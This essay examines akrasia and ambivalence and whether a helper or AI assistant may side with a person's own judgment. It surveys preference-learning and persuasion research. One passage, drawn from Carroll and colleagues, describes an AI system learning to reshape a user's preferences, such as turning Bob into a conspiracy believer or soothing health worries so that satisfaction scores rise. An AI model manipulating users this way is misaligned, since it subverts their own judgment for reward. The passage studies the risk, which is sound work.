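An akratic person judges one way and acts another, so a helper needs a reason to side with the judgment. One possible reason is that the judgment is more likely to be right. A smoker may weigh the calm of a cigarette against the harm to her lungs before concluding that she should stop, whereas her craving doesn't reflect that harm. But some judgments reflect fewer of the relevant considerations than the impulses that oppose them.

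The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry recounts Nomy Arpaly's example of Emily, who has always thought it best to get a PhD in chemistry. As the programme goes on, she becomes restless, sad and unmotivated, but whenever she reconsiders, she discounts these feelings and concludes she should persevere. In fact she has very good reasons to leave, since her talents lie elsewhere and the people who thrive in the programme are very different from her. One day she quits on an impulse, still believing she ought to stay. According to *It just dawned on me that* (2019), a short commentary on Arpaly's article, she realises only years later why she was so dissatisfied.

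Arpaly thinks Emily is more rational in quitting than she would have been in staying. Quitting conflicts with Emily's belief about what is best, but it fits many more of her other beliefs and desires, and Arpaly holds that a person's best judgment "is just another belief". *Rational Akrasia* (2009) quotes Arpaly's later book, where she adds that following one's best judgment can sometimes make one significantly irrational, when acting against it would make one only trivially so.

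One might object that Emily was merely lucky, because she could not have acted for reasons she didn't know she had. Arpaly replies that people often act for good reasons without deliberating. A tennis player has no time to deliberate about some of her shots, yet we may call them brilliant. People can also change their minds after long exposure to evidence without sitting down to think it over. In another version of the story, it dawns on Emily at the end of her third year that she should quit. Both examples show that people can respond to reasons without deliberating, but neither is quite like the original case. The tennis player has not concluded that she should hit the ball somewhere else, and the second Emily no longer judges that she should stay.

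Alison McIntyre made a similar argument in 1990 about Huckleberry Finn, whom Jonathan Bennett had discussed earlier. Huck judges that he ought to hand over his friend Jim, who has escaped from slavery, but he doesn't do it. This is wiser than following his judgment would be, because that judgment rests mainly on the property rights of Miss Watson, who claims to own Jim, and leaves out Huck's affection for Jim and much else that matters.

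Defenders of the traditional view can accept all this and still find fault with how Emily and Huck reason. Each judges where the balance of reasons lies and then acts against that judgment, which is a defect even if things turn out well. McIntyre seems to have moved partway towards this view. According to the notes to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, in 2006 she implicitly criticised her earlier self for neglecting this procedural side of rationality.

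The reply may well be correct, but it doesn't give a helper a reason to side with the judgment. Emily's judgment is inconsistent with her act, and she could fix that by withdrawing her resignation or by changing her mind about chemistry. The inconsistency alone is not a reason to prefer either option.

A helper who means to defer to someone's judgment also cannot make his support depend on its being correct. If he backed it only when he agreed with it, he would be acting on his own view. Any authority the judgment has over him must come from its being that person's answer to a question about their own life. Emily's friend therefore has some reason to respect her view about her career, even though it is mistaken. But Huck's choice matters far more to Jim than to Huck, so nobody should help send Jim back to slavery out of respect for Huck's judgment.

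Emily's friend can respect her view and still tell her that she seems miserable every Sunday evening, or that she never talks about chemistry unless someone asks. She could then reconsider with more of the relevant facts. Arpaly herself does not advise people to act against their best judgment, and it is hard to see how anyone could take such advice, since someone persuaded that she ought to quit would no longer judge that she ought to stay. Similarly, Emily's friend can argue that she is wrong about the PhD, but he cannot sensibly tell her that she is right to think she should stay but should leave anyway.

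### Reminding, obstructing and preventing

Suppose we change Bob's case so that he judges the operation best but refuses it anyway, because he dreads it. He is still competent, and his dread does not compel him to refuse. Presumably, the doctor still must not operate. She could truthfully say that she was doing what Bob thought best, but that would not excuse her, because Bob's judgment is about what he should agree to, and he has not agreed.

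Opponents of paternalism can make the same point about akrasia in general. By definition, the akratic smoker lights up freely and intentionally, so a friend who stops her to uphold her judgment overrides a choice that is also hers. In *Respect for what?*, Grill proposes that respecting a person's will means respecting both her choices and her preferences, with some priority for preferences that are informed and coherent. If he is right, step 4 is too simple, because the friend who backs the smoker's judgment defers to one part of her will while opposing another.

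How serious this is depends on what the friend does. If he only reminds her of her conclusion, he leaves her as free to smoke as before. According to *Misconceptions about nudges*, information, warnings and reminders put people in a better position to choose their own way. That is plainly true of people who forget, but the akratic smoker has not forgotten anything, so a reminder may do less for her. It could still make it harder for her to convince herself that tonight is an exception, although after a few evenings it may only annoy her.

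The friend might instead make the lapse harder by leaving the packet in the car. She can still smoke, but first she has to put on her shoes and go out in the rain. Her judgment that she should stop does not show that she would welcome this. People often think that they should do something and also that it is nobody else's business whether they do. The friend needs to know what she thinks about his help as well as what she thinks about smoking.

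The friend needs an even better justification for throwing the packet away or standing in the doorway. Her judgment against smoking is not enough on its own, just as Bob's judgment in favour of the operation does not entitle the doctor to perform it. The friend needs her permission, unless the danger is serious enough to justify stopping her whatever she wants.

People sometimes give that permission in advance. In Homer's *Odyssey*, Odysseus wants to hear the Sirens, whose singing lures sailors to their deaths. He has his crew tie him to the mast and tells them to tighten the ropes if he begs them to let him go. A smoker can similarly hand a friend her cigarettes on Sunday and tell him not to give them back during the week, even if she asks. She has then told him both what she thinks she should do and what *he* should do if she goes against it.

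If she asks for the packet on Tuesday while still thinking that she shouldn't smoke, her instruction and her present judgment both support refusing, and only her present choice opposes it. Richard Arneson's 1980 definition of paternalism, which Groll quotes, allows for such cases by mentioning a person's prior commitment as well as her present will. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry reports Federico Burdman's argument, based on addiction, that an adequate conception of self-control has to include support from other people and from one's surroundings. On that view, the smoker exercises self-control when she gives her friend the packet, and he helps her do so.

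However, a friend who has agreed to keep a packet of cigarettes for her does not have permission to hold her back by the arm on the way to the shop. She must also be able to end the arrangement, but it would be pointless if any request ended it. She could agree with him on Sunday that she can cancel only with a day's notice, and never after dinner.

### Better off, as judged by themselves

Public policy raises the same question on a larger scale. In their 2008 book *Nudge*, Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein argued that governments and companies should steer people towards better choices without forbidding any options. They called such steering a nudge, as when an employer enrols employees in a pension scheme but lets them opt out. The aim was to make people "better off, as judged by themselves". Sunstein (2017) explains what this standard means for three kinds of case in *'Better Off, As Judged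 By Themselves'*.

Some people know what they want, and a nudge helps them get it. Luke has heart disease and wants to take his medicines but sometimes forgets, so he is glad when his doctor sends him text messages. Other people have trouble controlling themselves. Ted smokes, wishes he had never started and has been unable to quit. When the government requires cigarette packets to carry pictures of people with serious illnesses, he cannot bear to look at them, and he gives up smoking. Ted welcomes the pictures both before and after they work, so Sunstein thinks that they clearly meet the standard. (As Sunstein describes him, Ted might be compulsive rather than akratic, but the standard would apply to him either way.)

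Sunstein also asked about 200 people online whether they had a self-control issue. Seventy per cent agreed and 22 per cent disagreed. He began the question by saying that many people believe they have such an issue, which may have encouraged respondents to agree. People can also admit to the problem without wanting someone else to deal with it.

Sunstein's remaining cases involve people who have no prior preference or whose preference changes because of the nudge. Thomas is seriously ill and isn't sure whether to have an operation with both risks and benefits. His doctor advises him to have it, emphasising what he could lose by refusing, and Thomas follows the advice. If the doctor had instead advised against it, emphasising what he could lose by going ahead, Thomas would have followed that advice too. Sunstein supposes that Thomas would be happy with the result either way. The doctor therefore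 cannot use the standard to decide which advice to give, although it still rules out any outcome that Thomas would regret. Sunstein thinks that to choose between the remaining options, we have to ask directly what would be good for people, or look at what informed people choose when they decide for themselves.

This supports step 6. Thomas has no answer for the doctor to follow, so the doctor has to rely on a view about what is good for Thomas. Thomas's later satisfaction cannot make this deference, because he would have been equally satisfied with the opposite advice. Similarly, the would-be father might thank a friend for talking him into having children, but he might equally have thanked the friend for talking him into taking the post abroad.

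Sugden (2017), in *'Better off, as judged by themselves'*, replies that Thaler and Sunstein switched between two interpretations of their standard, and that *Nudge* would have been less persuasive if they had kept to one. In a passage quoted in Collins's *Nudging and the problem of context dependent preferences*, he also says that the doctor directed Thomas's attention towards one set of considerations, and denies that this changed what Thomas prefers. If so, it is doubtful that Thomas's satisfaction shows what he thinks when he considers both sets.

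### Whether there is an inner chooser

Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) had already made a broader objection in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*. In *Nudge*, a bad decision is one a person would not have made with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control. To correct such decisions, a planner has to work out what the person would have preferred under those conditions. The three argue that this treats each of us as a perfectly rational chooser trapped inside a faulty psychological shell, and they see no reason to believe such a chooser exists.

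They illustrate the problem with Joe, who takes either cake or fruit at a cafeteria, depending on which is more prominent on the counter. To find out what Joe "really" prefers, they imagine SuperReasoner, who has Joe's feelings but also Einstein's intelligence, the memory of an IBM supercomputer and Gandhi's self-control. SuperReasoner knows exactly how much good the fruit would do him and how much he would enjoy the cake. But there may be no correct way to weigh health against pleasure, in which case he can't rank the cake and the fruit by reasoning. He still feels inclined to take whichever is at the front, and doing so breaks no rule of reasoning. His choices may then depend on the display just as Joe's do, and the planner has no hidden preference to discover.

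The experiments they discuss support the same conclusion. In one, students who had been given a coffee mug typically wanted at least $7.12 to sell it, while students choosing between a mug and money valued the mug at $3.12. In another, workers ordering a free snack for the following week were more likely to pick an unhealthy one if they ordered in the late afternoon, when most were probably hungrier. It seems irrational to let owning the mug or the time of ordering affect one's choice, but that does not show which valuation or which snack was right.

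This objection is powerful against anyone who claims to know what an ambivalent person wants deep down. A friend who tells the would-be father that he "really" wants children assumes an inner chooser with a complete ranking, and the man may have no such ranking. He might have a preference that he hasn't noticed, but the friend would need evidence of it.

This objection does much less damage to the claim about akrasia. Nobody has to reconstruct what the smoker would think under ideal conditions, because she already thinks she should stop, and says so. Infante and colleagues allow that a model with two conflicting systems may reasonably represent a drug user who repeatedly tries and fails to quit, but they are more sceptical of applying it to everyday inconsistencies.

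*The Econ within or the Econ above* defends Thaler and Sunstein's approach by appealing to "structural" rationality, which concerns whether a person's attitudes fit together. We can criticise someone's attitudes for not fitting together without supposing that she has a perfect reasoner inside her. The smoker's judgment conflicts with her intention to smoke, but, as with Emily, she could resolve the conflict by giving up either one. *Banishing the inner Econ and justifying paternalistic nudges* accepts that people construct their preferences when they face a choice, and therefore proposes a different standard for when they choose badly. This standard might help a planner to benefit people, but a planner who used it in place of their own judgments would no longer be deferring to them.

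The snack experiment still raises a difficulty for the smoker. If the time of day can affect which snack people order for next week, it might also affect what she concludes about smoking. Perhaps when she is coughing she thinks she should stop, and when she is at a party she thinks life is short. A friend who wanted to side with her judgment would then have to decide which of the two judgments to side with.

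### When the verdict lies in the past

The smoker who persuades herself on 9 January that a cigarette would be best tonight is a simple case of this difficulty. Step 3 does not describe her, because she is doing what she now thinks best, and she isn't ambivalent either. A friend who deferred to her present view would pass her the lighter.

So it is wrong, as stated, to claim that only the akratic person has a verdict a helper can side with. This smoker also reached a verdict against smoking, on New Year's Eve, but she no longer holds it and now judges it better to have the cigarette.

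She reached the earlier verdict calmly and will probably return to it by tomorrow afternoon. These are good reasons to think that she judged better on New Year's Eve. A friend may reasonably rely on them, but the friend is then assessing her judgments rather than deferring to them.

Medical ethics has a harder version of the same problem. Before developing dementia, a person may leave instructions about her treatment that conflict with what she later seems to want. As Groll explains, Ronald Dworkin distinguished "critical" interests, which only a competent person can have, from "experiential" ones, and argued that the critical interests take priority. Rebecca Dresser accepted the distinction but thought we should sometimes set the instructions aside if the patient's life now offers her reasonable pleasure and satisfaction. Agnieszka Jaworska argued that many people with Alzheimer's disease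 are still competent about much that affects their well-being, and we should often respect their current wishes.

Putting someone's past wishes first is controversial even when her mind has declined severely, so it must be harder to justify when she has only had a dreadful day at work. The smoker on 9 January is competent. Her friend can ask what has changed since New Year's Eve, and he can decline to buy cigarettes for her, since respecting her view does not oblige him to help her act on it. But he would need more than her old opinion to justify taking the cigarette out of her hand.

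He is in a stronger position if she gave him her cigarettes on New Year's Eve and told him to keep them through January, whatever she might say. He does not have to decide which of her judgments is better, because she told him which to follow. But he still has to interpret her instruction sensibly. She presumably meant him to refuse if she had a craving or made excuses, not if her father had died the day before.

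A helper can side with a person's own verdict against what she is doing if she holds that verdict now, or if she held it earlier and asked the helper to follow it. The verdict can be a commitment to one option, even without a judgment that it is better. Suppose John felt called to the priesthood but committed himself to his family without ever judging that life to be better. If he asks a friend to change the subject whenever he brings up the seminary, the friend who does so is acting on John's commitment.

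The man who changes sides every week shows why an earlier instruction is not always enough. On Sunday he might ask a friend to stop him applying for jobs, and on Monday to stop him looking at family houses. The friend has no reason to give either request priority, and would do better to remind the man of the other one.

### What an ambivalent person may have settled

An ambivalent person lacks an answer to one question, but step 5 allows that he has settled others. The would-be father may be certain that he doesn't want a life with neither children nor a career. If he talks of giving up both to go sailing and a friend reminds him of this, the friend is siding with a conclusion he has reached, although the reminder doesn't help him choose between the two lives that remain.

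He may also have settled when and how to decide. Suppose his employer wants an answer on Friday, and he has concluded that he should talk it over with his partner on Thursday evening. On Thursday he goes to the cinema instead, knowing that he shouldn't. He is still ambivalent about the post abroad, but he is akratic in putting off the conversation. A friend who asks whether he should be at home sides with his judgment about how to decide, without favouring children or career.

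People can even decide to let someone else choose. The undecided diner might ask his companion to order for him. If she orders the salmon, she backs one side of his conflict, but he asked her to choose, so step 6 needs an exception for people who delegate the choice. The exception is more doubtful when much is at stake. If the would-be father asked his sister to decide whether he should have children, she would have to wonder whether he would accept her answer or was only hoping that his reaction to it would show him what he wanted.

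Without such a request, a helper can still give an ambivalent person information, though the example of Thomas's doctor shows how easily this can become taking sides. Ventham and Coninx point out that being torn may lead someone to learn more about both options and imagine each more vividly. A friend could help Aoife do this before she decides about the job in Italy. But if he only sends her photographs of Italian hill towns, he is influencing her choice, even if every photograph is accurate.

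He doesn't have to hide his opinion either. If he tells the would-be father, "You would be good with children," the man can consider this and reject it. It is worse to quietly arrange matters so that only one option remains, and then describe the outcome as the man's own decision.

Having overridden nobody's will is a poor defence for a helper who does this, as Groll shows. Suppose Bob has no view about the operation because nobody has told him that he needs it. His doctor is still open to the charge of paternalism if she keeps this from him and operates before he can form a view. The would-be father's case is different because he knows about his choice, but other people still may not act on their own verdicts just because he hasn't reached one.

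Ventham and Coninx argue that ambivalence does not by itself justify others in stepping in, even to prevent suicide. They assume that intervening is at least sometimes right, but argue that some intrusive measures may be justifiable only if a person is not functioning well as an agent. Ambivalence alone does not show this, since being torn can be a proper response to things that really matter, so any justification has to rest on other facts about the case.

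This is compatible with step 6, which is only the claim that a helper who backs one side is supplying the answer, not that doing so is always wrong. When he does it unasked, he has to defend that answer by appealing to the person's good, and he should not claim to be carrying out her own judgment.

The friend's position changes once Aoife decides, even if she remains drawn to the other option. Ventham and Coninx follow Coates in holding that she can choose to act on one of her desires while still identifying with the other. If she takes the job in Italy in that state of mind, a friend who helps her pack is supporting her decision. If she cries while packing, he need not conclude that she is reconsidering.

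## How an AI assistant could tell which state a user is in

A woman deletes a video app from her phone on Sunday night and reinstalls it on Wednesday, and she does this six times in two months. She may be akratic, reinstalling the app each time while thinking she shouldn't. She may be ambivalent, never having settled whether she wants the app in her life. She may change her mind each time, deciding on Sunday that the app is a waste of time and on Wednesday that she was being too strict. Or she may have no conflict, and simply delete the app before busy days at work and reinstall it afterwards. An AI assistant with access to her phone would find the same twelve log entries in all four cases.

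An assistant can side with a user's own judgment only if she has one, so it first has to find out whether she does. Researchers were trying to infer what people value from inconsistent behaviour well before chatbots could ask them.

### Inferring preferences from inconsistent choices

Programs that learn preferences from behaviour usually assume that people choose what they value most, apart from random slips. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) points out that this assumption fails for someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A program might predict her behaviour well and still be wrong about what she values.

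They therefore built a theory of human error into the program. The program compares many possible people, who differ in what they value, what they believe, how steeply they discount delayed rewards and how randomly they choose. It then calculates how likely each would be to behave as the observed person did. Some are "naive" and expect to want tomorrow what they want today, while others are "sophisticated" and foresee that they will be tempted.

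In the test case, a person walks through a small town to get lunch. The shortest route to a vegetarian café passes a doughnut shop. A naive walker sets out for the café and ends up eating doughnuts, while a sophisticated walker with the same tastes takes a longer route to avoid the shop. The program received three walks by one person, who ate doughnuts twice and reached the café once, by the longer route. It gave a probability of 0.59 that she preferred the café. A version that did not account for temptation inferred that she preferred doughnuts. Of 50 people who saw the same walks, 54 per cent chose the café.

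The walker's detour is the most informative part of her behaviour, because people seldom go out of their way to avoid something that doesn't tempt them. Deleting an app may be similar evidence. But Evans and colleagues also showed that such evidence can easily mislead. The walker might have taken the longer route because she was heading for a noodle shop and didn't know it was closed. When people knew nothing about a walker's history or beliefs, they explained her route by a false belief or a simple preference more often than by temptation.

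The program cannot represent someone with no ranking, because it describes a person's values by giving each outcome a number, which makes every ranking it considers complete. It can represent great uncertainty about the numbers, but it still assumes that the person has a ranking. If it observed the would-be father accepting a promotion and then viewing family houses, it would have to attribute his behaviour to a near tie, temptation, a false belief or chance.

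The program cannot identify akrasia either. By the time the naive walker reaches the doughnut shop, her discounted preferences favour going in, and the program does not represent whether she also judges that she should walk on. It would therefore treat a smoker who lights up against her own judgment the same as one who has persuaded herself that tonight is an exception.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, considered an online platform that wants to make its users happy but can observe only how long they stay. They compare it to a party host who sees an empty bowl of potato chips and refills it, when the guest who emptied it was hoping he would take it away. In their model, each user consists of two decision-makers. "System 1" is impulsive and goes on to the next item whenever the last one appealed to it. "System 2" looks ahead.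 It decides whether to open the app at all, and whether to leave once system 1 loses interest. Two formulas describe a visit:

Expected number of items = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

Expected benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

Here q is the probability that system 2 still wants more after each item, and p is the probability that an item hooks system 1. While system 2 still wants more, an item is worth v to it on average. W is the value of whatever else the user could be doing. In both formulas, the first term covers the items the user wanted to see, and the second covers those she saw only because she was hooked.

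Suppose v is 3 and W is 1. A user with q = 0.9 and p = 0 sees ten items on average, wants all of them, and gains 20. Another user, with q = 0.8 and p = 5/6, also sees ten on average, but she wants only five and gains 5. The platform records the same average for both. If it makes the second user's feed harder to leave, her visits will lengthen to about 15 items and her gain will fall to zero. Beyond that point she stops opening the app, which Kleinberg and colleagues call going "cold turkey".

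This could explain why someone deletes an app that she uses heavily. She might then reinstall it just because W has fallen, for example on an evening when she has nothing else to do. So even with this model, we can't tell whether she has gone against her own judgment.

Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that platforms could survey users about how much time they want to spend and compare the answers with what they do. The second user would say five items and see ten. This should work well for people like the smoker, who know what they think they should do. But in their model, system 2 has a definite value for everything, and its preferences are the user's "actual" ones. That is close to the inner chooser whose existence Infante and colleagues doubted, and the model cannot represent someone whose reflective side is divided. If the would-be father were surveyed about how many hours a week he wanted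 to work, he might give one figure when thinking about children and another when thinking about his career.

### Preferences that an assistant can change

An assistant may also alter the preferences it is trying to learn. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) imagine a woman with health problems who asks her assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to forget that and order fast food. It is unclear which request the assistant should follow. If its developers had trained it to maximise her future satisfaction, it might have learned to soothe her worries about her health, since she would then be easier to satisfy.

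In Carroll and colleagues' formal framework, a person's way of evaluating outcomes can change from one step to the next, sometimes because of what the system does. In one example, a system can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. He would rate the first at −100, but seeing it would turn him into a believer who rates each later one at +100. If the system is scored by how Bob evaluates each step at the time, its best policy over more than two steps is to convert him, because it loses 100 points once and gains 100 at every later step. Scoring it by Bob's initial preferences would prevent this, but if he was already a believer, the system would keep him one. Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways of deciding which preferences should count. Each either encouraged influence that people would not want or was so cautious that the system would often do nothing.

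The would-be father seems especially exposed to this sort of influence because he hasn't reached a conclusion that could help him resist it. A system rewarded for his satisfaction could steer him towards whichever life it could more easily make him happy with. He might be content afterwards, but Sunstein's patient Thomas would also have been content whichever advice his doctor gave.

The framework still gives each person a full set of evaluations at every moment. It can represent the man who favours children on Sunday and his career on Monday, but not the same man on the train in between, when he has no settled view. The fast-food example also leaves out whether the woman still thinks she should eat better as she orders the burger, and we can't classify her without knowing that. Carroll and colleagues are cautiously hopeful because people help friends whose preferences change without a theory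 of how to do it, but a friend who was unsure what the woman thought would probably ask her.

### Questions that a person's preferences do not settle

A chatbot has an advantage over these models because its user can tell it "I haven't decided". It must then recognise that what she has said doesn't imply an answer. Hosseini, Khanna and Wang (2026), in *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models*, tested this in four language models (GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS 120B). They gave the language models rankings and asked matched questions, only some of which the rankings settled.

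One task was to compare bundles of items. If someone ranks pizza first, then sushi, burgers and tiramisu, she should prefer pizza and burgers to sushi and tiramisu, because pizza beats sushi and burgers beat tiramisu. But her ranking does not settle whether she would prefer pizza and tiramisu to sushi and burgers. The first bundle contains her favourite and her least favourite, and we don't know how much more she likes each dish than the next.

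When the ranking settled the comparison, the models' accuracy was 1.00 in eleven of the twelve combinations of model and type of ranking, and 0.85 in the other. When the ranking did not settle it, their accuracy never exceeded 0.20. They nearly always chose the bundle with the highest-ranked single item, so they would have picked pizza and tiramisu. They did this even when that bundle contained one item and the other contained 20. Nobody had told them that the person followed such a rule, and no model identified it as an assumption in more than 17 per cent of its answers.

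Hosseini and colleagues tried several remedies. Retelling the ranking as a story about someone choosing a meal made almost no difference to the two models they tested it on. Letting models write code did not help either, because the programs they wrote used the same rule. The two models tested on the meal story did better when the question concerned an item the person had never ranked than when only a comparison was missing. They answered that they couldn't tell in about a third to a half of the cases with an unranked item. That is discouraging for the would-be father, who could tell an assistant a great deal about both lives without saying how they compare.

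In another task, the models received a list of comparisons between pairs of items and had to say whether one item ranked above another. If the list puts A above B and B above C, then A ranks above C. If no such chain connects two items, their order can't be determined from the list. The models either answered freely or chose from options that included "not enough information". The table gives the proportion of correct answers for lists of 150 comparisons among 100 items.

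| Model | Settled, free answer | Settled, option offered | Open, free answer | Open, option offered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.17 | 0.10 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.23 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

With the option available, every model got all the open questions right. But Claude's accuracy on the settled questions fell from 1.00 to 0.33, because it tended to label those open too. GPT-5.2 and GPT-OSS had done well on open questions from the start, but largely because they stopped looking for a chain too soon. Only Gemini handled both kinds of question once it had the option.

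An assistant could make the same two mistakes with people. Because the would-be father mentioned a career first, the assistant might assume that he prefers it. If its developers then corrected that habit, it might treat the smoker's "I know I should stop" as just one side of an open question.

This is only an analogy, since the models read tidy lists rather than listening to someone who was torn. The experiments also counted a question as open whenever the *stated* preferences didn't settle it, even though the person might have had a preference she hadn't stated. So a model that correctly said "not enough information" would not have shown that it could tell an unknown ranking from one that didn't exist. Newer models have also replaced all four, and may behave differently.

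An earlier study, *Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2025), looked at indecision more directly, using older models. People and models chose which of two patients should receive a kidney, or could say they would flip a coin. People often took that option, but the models rarely did, even when the researchers reworded it as "I need more information". The study tested how models make their own choices, not whether they can recognise indecision in someone else.

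The researchers then trained four smaller models on the decisions of 132 people. The models began to give undecided answers, but more than 60 per cent of these were for cases where the person had made a choice, and the models missed over 75 per cent of the cases where the person had not. These errors were partly to be expected. One usually has to hear from someone to know whether she is undecided, and the models had only descriptions of the patients and no information about the person deciding.

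### Asking without supplying the answer

Asking people what they think may change what they think. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (Blair, Larson and Law, 2025) describes a system that helps people work out their values in conversation. In the larger of the paper's two studies, 21 participants watched characters collecting apples in a simple simulated orchard and judged whether one of them was behaving respectfully. The language model GPT-3.5 guessed which features each participant was relying on, suggested others, and asked whether they mattered. Participants could then revise their definition of respect. Finally, the system asked about the example it was most uncertain about.

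The system then predicted how each participant would judge new scenes. Its balanced accuracy was 68 per cent, compared with 59 per cent for a version without the reflective dialogue and 50 per cent for guessing. In the other study, nine participants decided what a self-driving car should do in moral dilemmas, and the system scored 65 per cent with the dialogue and 53 per cent without it. Reflection seems to have helped, although the predictions were still often wrong.

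Blair and colleagues report that the system's suggestions "actively shaped" people's definitions of respect. They consider this a benefit, because people in unfamiliar situations often have to construct their preferences. That is reasonable when the question is what counts as respect in a simulated orchard. But participants judged the test scenes after the dialogue, so the system may have done better partly because it had moved their standards towards features it had suggested. An assistant that asked the would-be father leading questions could likewise help to produce the verdict it was trying to find.

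Current AI systems can change people's minds when used to persuade. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In conversations about British policy, AI systems shifted opinions 4.6 points more on a 100-point scale than elite competitive debaters who had prepared for hours. In another experiment, AI raised more than three times as much money for charity as professional canvassers.

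The AI's advantage over debaters seems to have come from how much information it could supply. It wrote 294 words per reply on average, while the debaters wrote 54. An AI limited to human speed and length did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. But those debaters still moved opinions by almost ten points, so keeping messages short does not make them neutral.

Hackenburg and colleagues told their systems to persuade people about policies and charities, not about whether to have children. An assistant that only asks questions probably has much less influence. Still, when a user asks for the pros and cons of a job abroad, the assistant may give him 300 words in a few seconds, and it chooses which points to include. It would be safer to ask what he thinks before giving him a list.

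If the smoker says she is dying for a cigarette and the assistant invites her to weigh the pros and cons, it encourages her to reconsider her resolution under temptation, which Holton thought risky. It should ask what she has concluded, not whether her conclusion was right. The same question might make the would-be father feel pressed to come up with a conclusion, so the assistant should make it easy for him to say he doesn't have one.

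### What Anthropic asks of Claude

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out the values and behaviour that the AI company Anthropic intends for its Claude models, including how they should interpret users' wishes. To be helpful, Claude should pay attention to what users immediately want, the final goals behind their requests, and their unstated standards. It should also respect their right to make decisions about their own lives, and give weight to their long-term flourishing "without being paternalistic or dishonest".

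None of these is quite the same as the smoker's better judgment. The constitution describes a final goal as the deeper motivation behind a request, as when someone who wants a bug fixed also wants the whole program to work. If the smoker asks where she can buy cigarettes, her request goes against her better judgment. Concern for her long-term flourishing might lead Claude to mention her health, but Claude would have the same reason to mention health to someone who had concluded that smoking was worth the risk.

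The list does not distinguish akratic users from ambivalent ones, but an assistant could follow it and still treat them differently. Askell and colleagues tell Claude to look for the most plausible interpretation of what people want. The would-be father may want both lives and not have decided between them.

### Three conversations

When the woman with the video app next reinstalls it, the assistant could clear up much of the uncertainty by asking whether she thinks she should be reinstalling it and what she now makes of having deleted it on Sunday. If she says Sunday's decision was right and she is ignoring it, she is akratic. If she says she had a good reason to delete the app and has a good reason to reinstall it now, she is probably ambivalent. She might also reply that she deleted it because she had a deadline. One answer given in a hurry is weak evidence, so the assistant could ask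 again on a Sunday.

Now suppose the smoker told the assistant six weeks ago that she had decided to quit, and at 9:30 one evening she asks where she can still buy cigarettes. The assistant gives her the address and asks whether she still thinks she should stop. She says yes, but that she is going anyway. She has given her verdict, but hasn't said whether she wants help keeping to it. The next morning the assistant asks whether she would like it to do anything different next time. She tells it to remind her of what she said about her lungs, and to wait ten minutes before giving her an address. The assistant can then follow her instructions instead of guessing how much interference she would accept.

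She might instead have answered, like the smoker on 9 January, that she had thought it over and a cigarette would be best tonight. The assistant could ask what had changed, without arguing. If she said work had been dreadful, it might suspect she was rationalising, but it could not be sure. It would learn more by asking the next day what she thought of her decision. If she called it a lapse, she could tell the assistant how to respond on the next bad evening. If she said she no longer wanted to quit, the assistant should stop treating her old resolution as her current view.

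The would-be father asks for help with a letter accepting the post abroad. A week earlier, he had asked which neighbourhoods near his home had good primary schools. An assistant would do better to mention both requests and ask whether he has made up his mind or is still working it out. If it looked for one consistent goal instead, it might dismiss the school question as idle curiosity. When asked, he says he doesn't know.

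The assistant can then ask whether a slightly higher salary would settle the matter. He says no, which suggests that he doesn't regard the two lives as equally good. He also says that he wouldn't want anyone else to choose for him. But he has decided that he must talk to his partner on Thursday, before his employer's deadline, and he asks for a reminder. The assistant sets one, drafts the letter without sending it, and offers to find out about parental leave in the new post and schools near home. If he tells it on Friday to send the letter, it should do so, but it should not record that he prefers a career to children.
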